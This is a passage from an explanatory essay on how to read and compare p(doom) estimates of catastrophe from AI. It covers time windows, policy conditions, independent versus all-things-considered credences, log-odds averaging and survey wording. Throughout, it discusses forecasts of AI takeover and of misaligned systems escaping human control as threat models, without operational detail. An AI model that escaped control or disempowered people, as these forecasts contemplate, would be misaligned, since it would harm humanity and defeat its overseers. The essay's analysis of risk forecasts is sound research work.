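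Specialists also mix up time windows. In a 2021 discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith listed Ord's estimate as 10% by 2100, though Ord's window was a full century and ended about twenty years later. The difference is small, since 10% over a hundred years at a steady rate is about 8% over eighty. A larger mismatch came up in the same discussion. A critic thought Carlsmith's own estimate of 5% was too low, partly because he believed that most AI safety researchers would put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Carlsmith pointed out that this higher figure was for a catastrophe at any time, whereas his own covered only the period to 2070.

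People who repeat an estimate can also add a time window that the original quotation lacked. In the headline of Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that "things go really, really badly", with no date. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute cited that article for a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The reference to extinction may have come from Axios' explanation of p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity.

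## What the estimate assumes about policy and choice

Two people can agree on the outcome, the causes, the end date and how dangerous AI is, and still give figures more than five times apart, because they disagree about politics. Suppose both think AI has a 60% chance of killing everyone by 2050 if companies build it as fast as they can, and a 5% chance if governments restrain them. One is 90% sure that governments will. The other puts that at 10%. Their overall figures come from

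P(doom) = P(restraint) × P(doom | restraint) + P(no restraint) × P(doom | no restraint)

The first person gets 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%, or 10.5%. The second gets 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 60%, or 54.5%.

If they compared only these totals, they might argue about whether anyone can align superintelligence, even though they already agree on that. They should also agree on the value of a treaty, because anything that makes restraint ten percentage points more likely lowers either person's figure by 5.5 points.

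The 10.5% and 54.5% are unconditional forecasts, which include the chance that society responds to the danger. The 60% and 5% are conditional. Real forecasters use several conditions, and people often confuse two of them. "Current policy" means that companies and governments keep doing what they do now, which includes some safety research and some regulation. "No effort" assumes neither, so it should usually give a higher figure.

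An unconditional figure can also change because people act to reduce the risk or because new evidence changes how dangerous the threat appears. Ord illustrates both with climate change. People have cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which lowered the risk. Scientists have also found evidence that the temperature is less sensitive to emissions than they had feared, in which case that part of the risk was always lower than it looked. If the pessimist above came down from 54.5% to 10.5%, a listener would need to ask whether she now expects a treaty or now thinks AI is less dangerous.

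### With effort and without it

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* allow for a serious response to the risks. He wrote that assuming business as usual would have made them "substantially higher" but would have overstated the chance of an actual catastrophe. He compared humanity's situation to heading for a game of Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He thought people would remove one before pulling the trigger, and that with great effort they might remove the other.

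Two bullets in six chambers would mean a risk of one in three, compared with the one in six he published. Both figures cover all existential risks combined, so his 10% for unaligned AI would not necessarily have doubled to 20%.

In 2023, Christiano put the probability of AI takeover at 22%, assuming realistic efforts to prevent it. In the discussion that followed, he said it might be 50% with no policy effort at all. He then corrected himself, saying that the 50% covered only takeover by AI systems that humans build and should be compared with his 15% for those systems. He thought takeover might be 80–90% likely if nobody ever made any effort to prevent it, including by the later systems that AI would build, provided nothing else went wrong first.

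On the corrected numbers, effort removes 35 of the 50 percentage points. But Christiano doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent scenario. A company may stop its AI from deceiving customers only to improve its product, and this may also make a takeover less likely. He found it hard to separate such voluntary measures from regulation. He pictured a world where police forces and armies would still use AI to enforce the law, but governments would pass no new laws against AI. Someone who defined "no effort" differently could get a different number.

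*Success without dignity*, an essay on how humanity might avoid an AI catastrophe, has a more definite condition. It assumes that the research fields and communities focused on existential risk from misaligned AI will grow essentially no larger or more influential after the essay was written, and an observer could at least check later whether they had. Even under this assumption, its author sees a nontrivial chance of avoiding takeover.

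The commenter Christiano was answering had put the risk above 95% if AI governance was absent or mostly ineffective. That figure isn't directly comparable to Christiano's 50%, because the commenter clarified that they were assuming whatever measures people tried would be insufficient for the actual danger. This assumption nearly guarantees a high estimate, since only luck could then save anyone. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is about whether people will do enough, and the commenter was reluctant to give a number for that.

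Some of the disagreement was real. Christiano said he had very little idea how serious a problem takeover would be, while the commenter was confident that alignment was harder than building the AI. Christiano suggested that someone with that confidence might reasonably double his takeover figures.

### If someone builds it

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim. Getting a p(doom) from it also requires an estimate of the chance that someone builds superintelligence. A reader who is 95% confident in the title's claim, and thinks there is a 40% chance that a ban will prevent anyone from building superintelligence, has a p(doom) of 0.6 × 95%, or 57%.

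The Future Fund's 15% was also conditional, in its case on AGI being built by 2070. Someone who thought AGI by then was 60% likely would multiply the two to get an unconditional 9%. The condition didn't specify how carefully people would build AGI, so the 15% still averaged over good and bad policy.

A forecast can also depend on a condition about technology that later comes true. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. That rose to 1.5% on the assumption that language models gain several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. If models gained all these abilities, an expert who had given both numbers could no longer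 use 0.3% as their forecast.

In September 2026, Christiano warned that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence if people build it without more robust alignment. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) also gives an unconditional estimate of the overall risk, 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, which sounds at odds with the warning. Axios quoted the conditional warning but not the percentages, in an article that also gave Hubinger's 10% and Hinton's 10–20% with no condition on either.

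The two estimates are consistent. "I expect" has to mean more than 50%, so suppose it means 80%. If nearly all the risk comes from superintelligence without better alignment, the 15% implies about a 19% chance of that within three years, since 0.19 × 80% is about 15%. The other 81% includes futures in which alignment improves in time and futures in which superintelligence takes longer. He thinks full automation of AI research could be several months to several years away, so delay may account for much of the 81%. The 15% is therefore probably weak evidence that he expects companies to behave well.

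### A plan with odds attached

Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates cover nearly every term in the formula. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", in which the US and Chinese governments agree to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo discussed the plan's prospects in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The scenario's authors think Plan A or something like it has a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. If companies and countries keep racing, he thinks loss of control is more likely than not.

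Taking "more likely than not" as 50%, the lowest it could be, his overall risk would be between

0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 50% = 43%

and

0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 50% ≈ 48%

The calculation counts loss of control as a total catastrophe and leaves out futures with weaker restraint, so it only approximates his view. But the total changes little as the probability of Plan A varies from 5% to 20%. A reader would have to be far more optimistic about diplomacy to get a much lower total from the same conditional estimates. With an 80% chance of Plan A, for example, the risk would be 22%.

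### The same experts under two policies

The survey behind Scribner's chart asked about two policy scenarios, but the chart shows only one. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts answered in three rounds so they could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings.

"Catastrophic" was the top level of a five-point scale of harm. It meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. A wave of cyberattacks that cost $150 billion would therefore qualify even if it killed nobody.

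The business-as-usual scenario assumed that organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no measures aimed specifically at AI risk. In the other scenario, "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to address the risks. These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 for some of the 24 risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Proportion removed |
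|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk that starts higher has further to fall, so a large drop in percentage points does not necessarily mean the risk is easy to reduce. The last column partly allows for this. Competition is still the risk that policy would reduce most, and power centralisation is still among the harder ones to reduce. One expert said power centralisation is hard to reduce because the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

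The experts may have had different policies in mind. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the second scenario short so that details such as a percentage of GDP would not anchor people's answers. One expert could have imagined voluntary testing and another a strict licensing law. The 12% for dangerous capabilities is therefore an average of answers to somewhat different questions.

The survey also included no question about how likely each scenario was, so it has no unconditional figure. A reader who thinks the two scenarios are equally likely and the only possibilities would get about 17% for dangerous capabilities. Someone who expects an international ban would need a third estimate, which the experts did not give.

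A news item from the University of Queensland (2026), where part of the team works, left out the policy assumption. It reported that Michael Noetel, one of the lead researchers, said the experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next five years. In the study, the experts gave at least 10% to each of 18 separate risks under business as usual. The claim is roughly right under either scenario, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of one particular kind, and the estimate for dangerous capabilities stayed at 12% even with mitigation.

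### The charge of fatalism

Some critics would object to an unconditional p(doom) even if the speaker defined every part of it. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, said he grew frustrated with the term after routinely hearing people at AI companies use it as if their own choices could not change the outcome. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he calls it a "conceptual hazard", meaning that people can be led into mistakes just by using the concept. A LessWrong writer who considers p(doom) a dumb meme made a similar case in 2026.

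They first argue that the outcome depends on what people do. Nielsen thinks humanity could make choices that leave doom almost inevitable within decades, or choices that leave it extremely unlikely. An unconditional probability averages over these choices, so anyone who gives one is predicting them, as a gambler predicts the result of a match.

But the people who will make the choices don't need to predict them as a gambler would. The LessWrong writer illustrates this by asking readers how likely they are to say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute. An observer might want to estimate that probability, but readers can just decide whether to say it.

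The writer adds that a forecast can damage a joint effort. If a husband tells his wife that he sees an 8% chance of divorce within five years, she may conclude that he isn't committed and answer with 14%, and each new estimate weakens the marriage. Similarly, an AI executive who predicts that rivals will never slow down gives them a reason to think he won't either. The writer concludes that people with influence over the outcome should discuss where each choice leads and keep their overall probability estimates to themselves.

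Low figures cause a different problem, because some of them assume restraint. The writer has met people whose p(doom) is low because they think proceeding without restraint would obviously be extremely dangerous, and that humanity isn't stupid enough to do it. The optimist in the opening example is one of them. Her 10.5% depends on a 90% chance of restraint, and without restraint she would say 60%. A politician who hears only the 10.5% may decide that restraint is unnecessary, which is almost the opposite of what she meant.

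The step from "people can affect this" to "people should not forecast it" is weak. The LessWrong writer doesn't defend the strongest version of it, and agreed in the comments that a person can assign a probability to something they largely control. The remaining objection is to stating the number in public without the conditions it depends on, which I find convincing, particularly for low figures.

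### Forecasting a match while trying to win it

A commenter on the 2026 post replied that forecasting and deciding are separate tasks, and that a good leader does both. In the commenter's example, the captain of a high school football team facing top professionals should try hard to win and look for unusual tactics, but he is wrong if he expects to win. The commenter is pessimistic about AI in this sense, and dislikes it when people treat that pessimism as a character flaw rather than a considered opinion about the odds.

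Another commenter, replying to Nielsen, pointed out that people ask whether their country will win a war or whether a new virus will overwhelm the hospitals. Both outcomes depend heavily on human choices, but the answers still help people decide how much to sacrifice. The commenter thought that too low a p(doom) does practical harm at AI companies, because researchers who assume things will probably be fine keep working on more capable systems and avoid anything drastic that might get them ridiculed.

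The AI Futures Project publicly separates what it predicts from what it recommends. It calls Plan A a recommendation, and its authors support the plan even though they give it at most a one in five chance of happening.

The other common reply is that one person's choices barely affect the outcome. One commenter estimated that p(doom) would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between the best and worst choices they could make for the rest of their life. For this person, the forecast is practically the same as the forecast given their own best efforts, so the spectator's view is accurate. Someone asked another critic of p(doom) in person whether they really expected to shift the chance of the world ending by more than a couple of percent, and the critic admitted that this was a pretty good point.

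The LessWrong writer answers that people act as members of groups. If a thousand people could each lower the risk by 0.01 points, and the effects added up, together they would lower it by ten points. Real effects may not add up this way, since a treaty that falls just short of the support it needs achieves little. But all thousand would be wrong to give up because each contribution was tiny, just as a party's supporters would be wrong to all stay home on election day.

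Some defenders of this answer also make a stronger claim: people who reason in similar ways tend to reach the same decision, so a person who decides whether to bother is in effect deciding for everyone who thinks alike. One commenter thought that such a link between two minds probably fades very quickly as they become less alike. Another replied that people share so much evolution and culture that the link should be common. The ordinary version of the collective answer doesn't depend on this stronger claim, because people can also persuade each other, join campaigns and vote.

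But influence over AI is very unequal. If companies develop their most powerful systems in private, as one commenter expects during rapid progress, the outcome may depend on a few people. The reply about scale doesn't apply to them, because a chief executive who could delay a training run has more influence over the risk than a commenter who can change it by 0.01 points. Nielsen's complaint was about people inside the companies.

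### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Hubinger's 10% forecast became part of the policy argument when Darren Jones cited him in calling for a treaty. If enough governments listened, the forecast could prove too high because he published it, which would make it self-defeating.

The opening example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the public believes the pessimist's 54.5% and is so alarmed that restraint becomes 90% likely. The risk then falls to 10.5%. If she publishes 10.5% instead, people relax, restraint falls back to 10%, and the risk returns to 54.5%, so either figure becomes wrong once the public believes it.

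A figure somewhere in between might survive publication. If the chance of restraint always equalled the published p(doom), so that a figure of 30% produced a 30% chance of restraint, the stable figure x would satisfy

x = 60% − 55% × x

which gives about 38.7%. No real public responds so predictably, so a forecaster could not expect to find the stable figure this way.

A forecast can also come true because people believe it. Suppose that each AI company will slow down only if it expects the others to. If they all believe a forecaster who gives restraint a 90% chance, they mostly slow down, and her 10.5% is correct. If they all believe one who gives it a 10% chance, they mostly race, and her 54.5% is correct. The evidence about AI is the same in both cases, so a forecaster can't use it to decide which forecast to publish. The 60% risk without restraint and the 5% risk with it don't depend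 on which forecast the companies believe.

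## A person's own impression and the credence left after hearing others

A forecaster who has settled the outcome, the causes, the time window and the policy assumption can still honestly give two probabilities, one based on their own impression and one that also accounts for other people's opinions. Geoffrey Hinton gave both in June 2024, in a question-and-answer session with the AI evaluator METR. He said he actually thought the existential threat was more than 50% likely, but that he doesn't give that figure because other people think the risk is lower. He put it at 10 to 20% after taking into account "the opinions of everybody I know".

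Most people have seen only one of Hinton's two figures. Six months later, The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) gave the 10% to 20%. So did The Conversation and TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever*, though the three outlets don't agree on whether he meant extinction or takeover. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives only his "more than 50 percent". The page correctly labels this as his personal estimate but doesn't mention that he lowers it to 10% to 20% after taking his friends' opinions into account.

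A weighted average gives a rough idea of how far he moved. Take his own view as 50%, about the lowest it could be, and his adjusted view as 15%, the middle of his range. If the people he knows average 5%, he gave his own view a weight of about 22%:

0.22 × 50% + 0.78 × 5% ≈ 15%

If they average 10%, the weight was only one eighth. So nobody can infer Hinton's own impression from the 10–20% without knowing whom he listened to and how much he trusted them.

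It is also hard to tell why such a figure changes. The Guardian reported that Hinton had raised his estimate and thought progress was "much faster" than expected, a reason based on his own view of AI. But a figure adjusted for other people's opinions would also rise if his friends became more worried, even if he had learned nothing new about AI.

### Reasons and the people who hold them

Hinton's figure of more than 50% is his independent impression, and his 10 to 20% is his all-things-considered credence. Michael Aird explained in a 2021 guide on the Effective Altruism Forum that an independent impression can include other people's reasons, as far as the person knows them. It leaves out only the fact that those people hold their beliefs.

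Suppose a forecaster's p(doom) is 40%. A colleague argues that companies are running out of good training data, and after checking the argument, she lowers her estimate to 30%. Her independent impression is now 30%, even though the idea was his. Then she learns that this colleague, whose judgement she respects, puts p(doom) at 5%. He has no further arguments, but she thinks he may be seeing something she can't, so she settles on 20%. The 20% is her all-things-considered credence, and her independent impression is still 30%.

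*Independent impression*, an entry in the same forum's wiki, traces the idea to the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, where a commenter, Rolf Nelson, complained that this kind of belief had no generally accepted name. In response, Finney (2008) asked readers of *Naming beliefs* to suggest one, and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "independent impression". Finney thought an independent impression was arguably the more helpful kind of belief to know, even for "majoritarians", who habitually follow the majority. They can't follow it unless its members report what they think for themselves.

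Aird gives an example from his own work on existential risk. He found it plausible that an unrecoverable dystopia was more likely than extinction and deserved more attention than it got. Few people who had thought hard about the subject agreed, so he moved his view partway towards theirs and used the adjusted view to choose his research. He still told people his original view, because a community in which everyone reports only their adjusted view can become too certain and too uniform.

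### Inside and outside views

Many people call these two figures the "inside view" and the "outside view", terms that come from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who used them for something else. *Beware the ‘inside view’* describes how Kahneman assembled a team in the 1970s to write a school textbook on decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how much longer it would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40% had never finished. He couldn't think of any that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten, and the team's own book took eight.

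The team had taken the inside view, reasoning from its own plan and the chapters it had already written. The outside view starts instead from the record of similar cases. Neither view involves deferring to other people. Fox answered the second question from facts he knew himself, so a forecast of seven to ten years would have been both his independent impression and an outside view. Even if his colleagues had deferred to one another by averaging their first guesses, they would still have said two years.

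In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people had stretched "outside view" beyond Kahneman's method to cover extrapolating a trend, trusting a survey of experts, correcting for a bias by feel, and marking down an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on both his list of things people call outside views and his list of things they call inside views. He worried that the other methods were gaining prestige from the good record of Kahneman's, and he wanted people to drop both terms and say which method they meant. One reader hadn't noticed the problem, since people usually make clear what they are extrapolating or whom they trust. Yudkowsky expected the abuse to continue under new names. He pointed out that in the experiments supporting Kahneman's method, the new case is of the same kind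 as the old ones, such as how late someone will be with this year's Christmas presents, given past years.

Superintelligence has no comparable set of past cases, but some people use loose analogies instead. A LessWrong commenter described considering what happened when humans met Neanderthals, and how often the first governments to train standing armies suffered coups. The commenter chose and judged these analogies personally, so the resulting figure is an independent impression. The commenter was correcting the writer who calls p(doom) a dumb meme. That writer had described an outside view as if it mainly meant adding up other people's opinions, and conceded that the wording was a bit sloppy.

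### The case for moving towards other people

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that in virtually all cases, people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any one other person who is equally well placed to judge.

Lewis's main example is a disagreement about a tree. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed. Adam is still 80% sure that the tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. Oliver, who hasn't seen it and knows only that they are equally reliable, should say 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, because neither has a better reason than Oliver to think the other made the mistake.

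Adam has seen the leaves and Oliver hasn't, but Adam already took the leaves into account when he arrived at 80%. If he averages with Beatrice and then shifts back up because of the leaves, he counts them twice.

Lewis also compares people to cheap thermometers. If each reading is off by a random amount, the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so the average of ten readings is about three times as accurate as a single reading, and the average of a hundred is ten times as accurate. By this reasoning, Hinton was right to lower his estimate and perhaps should have lowered it further. A weight of 22% on his own view is roughly what it would deserve if he were one of four or five equals, and he presumably had more than four other people's opinions to consider.

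*Disagreement* (Frances and Matheson, 2018) describes four philosophical positions on such cases. On the Equal Weight View, which is close to Lewis's, Adam should give Beatrice's opinion as much weight as his own. On the Steadfast View, he may keep his 80%. On the Justificationist View, he may keep it if his original reasons were strong enough, just as someone who knows that two and two make four needn't compromise with a friend who gets five. On the Total Evidence View, he has to consider the leaves and the disagreement together, so if the leaves do point to an oak, 60% may be too low, however reliable Beatrice usually is.

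Lewis admits that only a minority of the philosophers who study disagreement accept views like his, so by his own equal weight rule he should probably give his view up. He avoids this by being modest about every question except whether to be modest, a solution he admits is inelegant. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, reports that critics have already written an "obituary" for the broader idea that equals should move towards each other when they disagree, but defends the idea.

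### Whom to listen to

The self-defeat problem mostly interests philosophers. For someone adjusting a p(doom), a more practical difficulty is deciding whom to count as an equal. Lewis discusses someone in the early 1940s who wanted to know whether a bomb could ever be many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing explosives. Experts on explosives would have said no, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To choose between them, the person needed to realise that the question was really about physics.

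AI forecasts have the same problem. If a forecaster at 30% treats the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 as the opinion of one equal, she should come down to about 15%. If she decides that they didn't understand the technology, and that her equals are safety researchers who also average 30%, she should stay at 30%. Either choice requires her to judge how well each group understands AI, and she can hardly do that without relying on her own views about AI. Hinton's "everybody I know" has this problem too, because he helped invent modern AI and so his acquaintances are an unusual group.

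The thermometer argument also assumes that people make independent errors. Suppose half of the variance in each person's error comes from something they all share, such as having read the same few books and blog posts. Averaging a hundred people's estimates then leaves an error 71% as large as one person's, instead of the 10% expected if errors were independent, and adding another thousand people would hardly reduce it.

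Deference can also harm the group. Lewis concedes that if everybody deferred, nobody would collect new evidence, and opinion would stagnate. A reader of his essay simulated a crowd guessing the weight of a cow, in which each person announces a weighted average of what they see and the crowd's average so far. The more people defer to the crowd, the more slowly its average approaches the true weight, because early guesses keep influencing later ones. With no deference, the first person's observation makes up 1% of the average after a hundred people have guessed. If everyone after the first gives the crowd's average a weight of 50%, that share rises to about 11%, and at 90% it rises to about 66%.

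Lewis proposes keeping both figures, which he calls "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". People can then develop an unpopular theory while recognising that it is probably wrong. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who sees himself as a "worker ant" nudging his profession towards his own view of macroeconomics, but thinks that if he were dictator he should follow the consensus.

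### The chance that the argument is flawed

Even a forecaster who had never met anyone who disagreed with her would have a reason to distrust a very high or very low figure, because her argument might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters, with the safety of particle colliders as their main example. When a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, they argue, it has really estimated the probability given that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability a reader needs is

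P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The last term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. If the disaster did happen, the report's argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that the report is wrong. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many mistakes never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors.

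They divide the ways an argument can fail into its theory, its model and its calculations. Few p(doom) figures involve much calculation, so the weak points are more likely to be the theory (that very capable AI systems will tend to seek power, for example) or the model that breaks a takeover into steps. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure of her theory, 80% sure of her model if the theory is right, and 99% sure of her sums. Her argument is sound with probability

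0.9 × 0.8 × 0.99 ≈ 71%

If the argument is unsound, she would fall back on a p(doom) of 10%. An argument that led her to 99% should therefore leave her at about 73%. One that led her to 0.01% should leave her at about 2.9%, which is nearly three hundred times 0.01%. One that led her to 10% should leave her at 10%.

The discount therefore matters most for estimates near 0% or 100%, and it lowers confident pessimists' estimates as well as raising confident optimists'. Ord and colleagues say that a moderate estimate hardly moves, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%, but that holds only if flaws are rare or the fallback is close to the original figure. If the forecaster above would fall back on 1%, her 10% drops to about 7.4%.

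An all-things-considered credence has to include this discount. An independent impression, as Aird defines it, could include it too, because people can doubt their own arguments without hearing anyone else's opinion, but they often leave it out. The LessWrong writer who dislikes p(doom) has failed in every attempt to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence goes well without some mysterious breakthrough, and says, "In that sense, my P(doom) is 100%." The writer knows that 100% isn't a valid probability and that humility lowers it a lot, but still offers it as the number to use in an average.

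If several capable people have read a forecaster's argument and still give a much lower figure, they may have noticed a flaw, even if they can't put it into words. That possibility gives her a reason to lower her estimate of P(A), even if she doesn't consider any of them her exact equal.

### Counting one guess twice

The same LessWrong writer uses a jar of beans to explain why averaging goes wrong when people have already adjusted their guesses after hearing others. One person guesses 1,000 beans. An expert was about to write 5,000, which would have made the average 3,000, but sees the first guess, thinks "I'm probably too high", and writes 3,000 instead. That may well be a better guess than 5,000, but the average of the two answers is now 2,000, because the first guess makes up all of one answer and half of the other, or three quarters of the result.

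This can easily happen with p(doom). Suppose a researcher's independent impression is 50% and three friends each have an impression of 5%. The average of the four is about 16%. She gives her friends' impressions the same weight as her own, so she adopts 16% and tells a journalist that this is her p(doom). Her friends don't adjust, and each says 5%. The journalist averages the four answers and reports just under 8%, about half of what he would have found if she had told him her independent impression.

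If all four had adjusted, the average would have been right, at 16%, but the journalist would have been misled in a different way. The four identical figures would have looked as though the researchers had reached them separately, when none had, and the journalist would not have learned that one of the four thinks doom is as likely as not.

Kahneman avoided this problem by asking everyone on his team to write down their estimate before any discussion, though the estimates were still wrong by six years. He advises collecting judgements confidentially whenever a group has to estimate something.

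### Averaging 60% and 5%

People disagree about how to combine two impressions even when they are independent. If one forecaster says 60% and another says 5%, the plain average is 32.5%.

Many forecasters prefer to average log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 60% is 3 to 2 and 5% is 1 to 19. Log-odds are the natural logarithms of the odds, here about 0.41 and −2.94. Their average is about −1.27, which converts back to a probability of about 22%.

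The answers differ because the step from 5% to 0.05% is large in log-odds. If the second forecaster says 0.05% instead, the plain average drops from 32.5% to 30%, but the log-odds average drops from 22% to under 3%. Combining 5% with 99.9999% gives a plain average of 52.5% and a log-odds average of 99.6%. The LessWrong writer's 100% can't be included in a log-odds average because its log-odds are infinite. One overconfident person can therefore dominate a log-odds average, which is a serious drawback when some published figures are so close to 0% or 100%.

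*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on LessWrong, considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The plain average is 5.5% and the log-odds average is about 3.2%. If one of the experts must be right and each is equally likely to be, the answer is 5.5%. The choice of average can also change what someone should do. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined choosing between a sure 10 units of value and a gamble that pays 500 or nothing, where two experts put the chance of winning at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 using the plain average, which makes it better than the sure 10, but only about 5 using the log-odds average.

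Sometimes no average of experts' probabilities gives the right answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows this with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Someone who has seen one flip land heads should give heads a probability of 2/3 on the next flip. If two experts both say 2/3 because they saw the same flip, the combined answer is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, the combined answer is 3/4, which is higher than either expert's figure. Forecasters imitate this by "extremizing", which means averaging and then pushing the result further from 50%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the average needs little extremizing when the forecasters work closely as a team, and a lot when the forecasts come from widely different sources. Most people who publish a p(doom) have read the same arguments, so their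 average probably needs little extremizing.

When p(doom) estimates are combined, it isn't even clear whether the result should be higher or lower than the individual figures. Suppose two forecasters have entirely separate evidence and both arrive at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If both began at 1% (1 to 99), each forecaster's evidence multiplied the odds by 11, and applying both pieces of evidence gives odds of 121 to 99, or 55%. If both began at 50%, each forecaster's evidence divided the odds by 9, and applying both gives 1 to 81, or about 1.2%. Readers can't tell from the published figures which result is right, because it depends on where the forecasters began.

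This is a good reason to ask people what changed their minds as well as where they ended up. The LessWrong writer invents a pessimist called Gloomer, whose temperament alone leads him to start at 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct. He hears about a promising alignment technique and comes down to 9 to 1, a p(doom) of 90%. But his only evidence favors a good outcome by 11 to 1, so anyone below 90% who averaged in his figure would move in the wrong direction.

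### Which figure to use

Independent impressions are better for averaging, but all-things-considered credences are a better guide to action. Hinton's 10 to 20% is useful to a minister who will speak to no other researcher, because he has already adjusted it for other people's views. His "more than 50%" would be more useful to a minister who surveys fifty researchers, since she will hear from his friends directly and can judge for herself how much each of them knows. People may also shade the number they give in public to fit in with colleagues, which is different from deferring to their judgment and helps neither minister.

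In 2009 Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed that people separate beliefs based only on evidence they had verified themselves from beliefs that also draw on other people's impressions. The economist Robin Hanson liked the proposal but doubted that the line was so clear, because he saw a range of indirection between the two kinds of belief. He asked, for example, which side a fact belongs on if one person recently looked it up in an encyclopedia and another vaguely remembers looking it up long ago.

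Hardly anyone has an independent impression of AI risk by Salamon and Rayhawk's standard. A forecaster who expects superintelligence by 2030 may have got that date from METR's measurements and from other people's forecasts, and neither she nor those people have repeated the measurements. She probably first heard of misalignment from someone who was already worried about it, and her sense of which objections are silly came from the people she talks to.

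She can still leave out other people's estimates. If she knows that a colleague's estimate is 5%, and that the same survey will include him, she can ask what she would say if she had heard his arguments but not his number. Her answer won't be fully independent of his, because they have read the same things, but his 5% will count only once.

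## How the wording of survey questions changes the answers

Surveys are less ambiguous than casual p(doom) figures because everyone answers the same written question. If the organisers randomly assign respondents different versions of the question, they can also measure how much the wording matters. The groups then differ only by chance, so a large gap between their answers must come from the wording. A disagreement between two separate surveys is harder to attribute to wording, because the respondents and dates usually differ too.

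### Three versions of one question

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2023. It wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took the survey. The group repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 the *FAQ* on its methods still described the results as "coming soon". AI has changed so much since 2023 that the 2023 results are a poor guide to what researchers think now, but they are still as useful for showing how wording changes answers.

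Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the general version, the cause was "future AI advances". In the control version, it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The century version repeated the general one and added "within the next 100 years". The medians and means here come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the last column comes from the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025):

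| Version | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Century | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The control version describes a narrower event than the general one. Both cover an AI system that escapes human control and kills everyone, but only the general version also covers a dictator using perfectly obedient AI to disempower humanity. It is therefore inconsistent to give the control version a higher probability, yet its median answer was twice as high.

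Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Someone who answers 5% to the general version may just disagree about AI with someone who answers 10% to the control version. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so two groups this large should hold nearly the same opinions on average. If all respondents had already had coherent probabilities for both events, the control group's median should not have been higher, except by chance.

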